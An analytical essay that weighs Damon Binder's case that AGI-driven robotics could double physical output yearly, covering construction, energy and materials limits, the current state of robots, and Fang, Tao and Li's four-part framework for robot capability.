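Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, makes the fullest recent case against a physical limit in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He assumes that AI can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost, but that there is no other new technology and no AI that improves itself into superintelligence. He concludes that physical output could then double about once a year.

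The argument begins with control. An AI that can do every remote job can predict how objects move, because mechanical engineers and animators need that skill. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, and operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. But these machines lacked a cheap means of control. Binder points out that people farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

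If robots can do the job, their price is unlikely to stop firms from buying them. A humanoid robot uses much the same kinds of parts as a car. If it costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks of round-the-clock work. This assumes that the robot works as fast as a person and is never idle or under repair. But a robot that works at half a person's speed and spends 60% of its time idle or under repair would still pay for itself in about seven months, not counting electricity and computing.

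People now consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Once investment can produce workers too, as in Hanson's model, far more of the output can go into expansion. Finally, Binder calculates the fastest rate at which the whole economy could expand, using a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann and input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other.

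Suppose a factory makes equipment equal to its own value each year, and every $1 of factory needs $0.50 of power equipment to run it. To expand in balance, the economy has to build both, so it grows at 1 ÷ 1.5 = 67% a year and doubles in about 12 months. If the power equipment costs $1.50 instead, growth is 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40% and doubling takes 21 months. Binder does the equivalent calculation for 402 US industries, using 2017 tables. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive hardly changes his result, because they are a small part of what such an economy builds. If people consumed half of that economy's output, it would double every 20 months.

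In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder also lets firms switch to production methods that suit cheap labour, which lowers his central estimate for the doubling time to four to eight months.

The transition would start more slowly because the economy has few machine tools to spare. In Binder's simulation, electricity generation doubles in about four years and doubles again in another two. Robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Prices of physical goods rise at first because investors outbid everyone else for machinery, and more people may work in factories while the boom lasts.

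### Does mastering remote work mean mastering robots?

Binder's first step is partly true by definition. Steering a robot from a distance is a remote job, so an AI that can do every remote job can steer robots. But this also means we can't say such an AI has arrived until it steers robots well. Progress in mathematics or coding may be little help in predicting when that will happen. Binder accepts that current systems are not close to such an AI.

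Readers of both popular versions of Kording and Marinescu's argument raised a similar objection. One wrote under Kording's essay that if robots are held back mainly by intelligence, smarter AI will speed up robotics nearly as much as everything else. Kording and Marinescu's paper relies instead on prices. Industrial robots fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, or about 5% a year, while the price of a given level of AI halves every six months. That comparison settles the matter only if the obstacle is the price of the robot arm, rather than the cost of programming every movement, which AI could reduce.

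Kording and Marinescu also reply that if robots take over some physical work, forecasters can rename the two sectors "machine domain" and "human domain" and keep the equations. This works while the human domain stays the same size. If it keeps shrinking, so does its weight in total output, and wages in their simulations are sensitive to that weight. With a weight of 0.35, wages rise throughout automation, but with 0.2 or 0.1 they drop sharply towards the end. They agree that wages would fall to zero if machines could replace all labour, but consider this unlikely because complex robots are expensive and governments may regulate them.

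Binder argues that if people still have to do 5% of tasks, workers from the other 95% can move to them, so production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of workers. Jones and Tonetti's model gave a gain of only 3.6 times for the same 5%, largely because it did not move displaced workers to the remaining tasks. A forecast therefore depends on how easily people can learn those tasks.

### Construction times, energy and materials

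A factory that takes two years to build makes nothing in the meantime. Körding and Marinescu give an average of 25.6 months for manufacturing projects worth over $100 million. Binder includes construction lags and still gets a doubling time well under two years. A rough check is possible with the formula

g = r·e^(−g·T)

where *r* is the growth rate without delays, T is the delay in years, and *g* is the growth rate that results if builders pay for everything at the start. If all equipment took 25.6 months, a doubling time of 12 months would become 25, and one of six months would become 17. Delays therefore hurt the faster forecasts more, as Part 3 of Binder's series also says. This check is pessimistic, since a machine tool takes less time to install than a chip plant takes to build, and robot crews could work at night. But it suggests that a doubling time of four to eight months needs much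 faster construction as well as cheap labour.

Energy sets another limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* defines a power system's energy payback time as the time it takes to produce the energy used to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days, and an economy that runs on such panels can't grow faster than 10% a day. With a payback time of one year, the fastest possible doubling would take about eight months, even if nothing else limited growth. The analysis looks for the system with the shortest payback time and allows for decades of engineering advances in its design, so it is a reasonable way to find a physical limit but a poor guide to the first ten years.

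Materials look less restrictive. Mining is only about 1% of output, so ores could become several times as expensive without slowing growth much. Oil is the exception, because Binder expects cheap reserves to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. He thinks that switching to solar, batteries and nuclear power would make the economy's doubling time closer to two years than one. Commenters on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* disagreed over the details, with one arguing that four hours of battery storage is far too little to make solar power reliable. The discussion also covered turning coal or gas into oil, which companies already do on a small scale.

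These limits lengthen the doubling time from one year to perhaps two or three. That is still far shorter than today's, so they are not a strong objection to Binder's conclusion if his assumption about AI holds. Most of the uncertainty is in that assumption. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, seems right in commenting that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is.

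In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho complain that people have thought hard about how good AI might become, but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to build. They suggest picking one technology, defining it precisely, stating what the AI can do and how many copies run, and then estimating how long development would take. Fruit fly populations can double in days, but they consider this weak evidence about industrial growth because nobody knows whether industry could behave like that. The only public example of such an analysis they could think of was Binder's work on energy.

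A general-purpose robot that can replace a building worker would be a good next subject. Binder's tables are reliable on how steel and machine tools are made today, but they don't cover robots that do building work, so he has to make assumptions about those.

### Where robots stand

Evidence from current robots supports the claim about cheap hardware better than the claim about general skill. According to Binder, the Chinese company Unitree sells its G1 humanoid for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly aims to sell its Optimus for $20,000. But the G1 is the size of a child and Tesla's figure is a target, so neither is yet the price of a machine that does an adult's job. The best learning-based systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers, but such demonstrations don't show how often the robots fail.

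More than four million industrial robots are in use worldwide, mostly on fixed, repetitive jobs. A modern car plant with 1,000 of them still employs 3,000 to 5,000 people. Driverless taxis can handle an unpredictable environment, but they took years to develop for just one task, driving. This is some evidence that a single breakthrough won't cover all physical work.

### Is embodiment one capability or four?

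Fang, Tao and Li (2026), in *Capability Thresholds and Manufacturing Topology*, argue that a single measure of automation hides what matters. They score robots from 0 to 1 on four dimensions:

- Dexterity is the fraction of an industry's manipulation tasks that the robot can do, weighted by economic value.
- Generalisation is the probability that it succeeds at a new variant of a task after a few demonstrations.
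- Reliability is the probability that it gets through a standard shift without human help.
- Tactile-vision fusion is the fraction of quality-critical inspection and handling tasks that it can do by combining touch and sight.

Each of these affects factories differently. A plant where robots do 70% of the work still needs parking, break rooms, heating and a town nearby for the people who do the rest. It can move away from its workforce only when dexterity is close to complete. Generalisation affects how small a factory can be. The smallest worthwhile production run is roughly

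(fixed costs + cost of switching products) ÷ profit per unit

Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $1 million and switching costs of $4 million, and earns $50 on each unit. It has to make 100,000 units to break even. If robots learn the new product from a few demonstrations and switching costs drop to $200,000, it has to make only 24,000, which a single large city might buy.

Fang and colleagues combine the scores into thresholds at which an industry's best locations would change:

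| Industry | Current dexterity, generalisation, reliability, touch | Threshold | Expected change | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 0.70, 0.30, 0.99, 0.40 | Dexterity 0.92, generalisation 0.70, reliability above 0.995 | Assembly moves closer to customers | 5–8 |
| Aircraft | 0.45, 0.15, 0.997, 0.35 | Dexterity 0.80, generalisation 0.75, reliability 0.999 | Smaller plants in more places | 10–15 |
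| Fresh food | 0.40, 0.25, 0.97, 0.20 | Dexterity × reliability above 0.90, generalisation 0.60, touch 0.70 | Processing on farms and in cities, without local workers | 8–18 |

Fang and colleagues define reliability over a whole shift but calculate with it as if it applied to a single operation. On a line of 50 stations that each succeed 99% of the time, all 50 succeed in only 0.99^50 = 61% of cycles. At one cycle a minute, the line stops every two or three minutes and needs people standing next to it. If 99% is instead each station's chance of getting through an eight-hour shift, as in the definition, the same line has a failure on about four shifts in ten and needs only somebody on call.

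Dexterity and touch also overlap, because plugging in a delicate connector counts towards both. Both scores depend on the industry's current mix of tasks, so redesigning the product would change them even if the robot stayed the same. Binder expects companies to make such changes, for example by attaching tools directly to robot arms so that nothing has to grip them. An electronics firm could probably avoid much of the dexterity threshold in this way, but a food company can't redesign produce such as strawberries.

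Nobody has tested the framework on data. Fang and colleagues call their thresholds order-of-magnitude estimates and leave measurement to future work. They also assume, rather than show, that factories would relocate suddenly once robots pass a threshold. Fang and both co-authors work with LeTau Robotics. Their main example of a place with an ideal climate for robot factories is the Denver area, where two of the three have university posts.

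The case for splitting embodiment into four abilities is stronger than these numbers. A robot that can do almost anything but needs rescuing every few minutes saves little labour, while one that does a single job for months without help can already pay for itself in a car plant. A forecaster who tracks only robot prices, or only the year's best demonstration, would miss this difference. To find out whether the four abilities improve at different rates, researchers would have to measure them in the same robots, at real workplaces, over several years.
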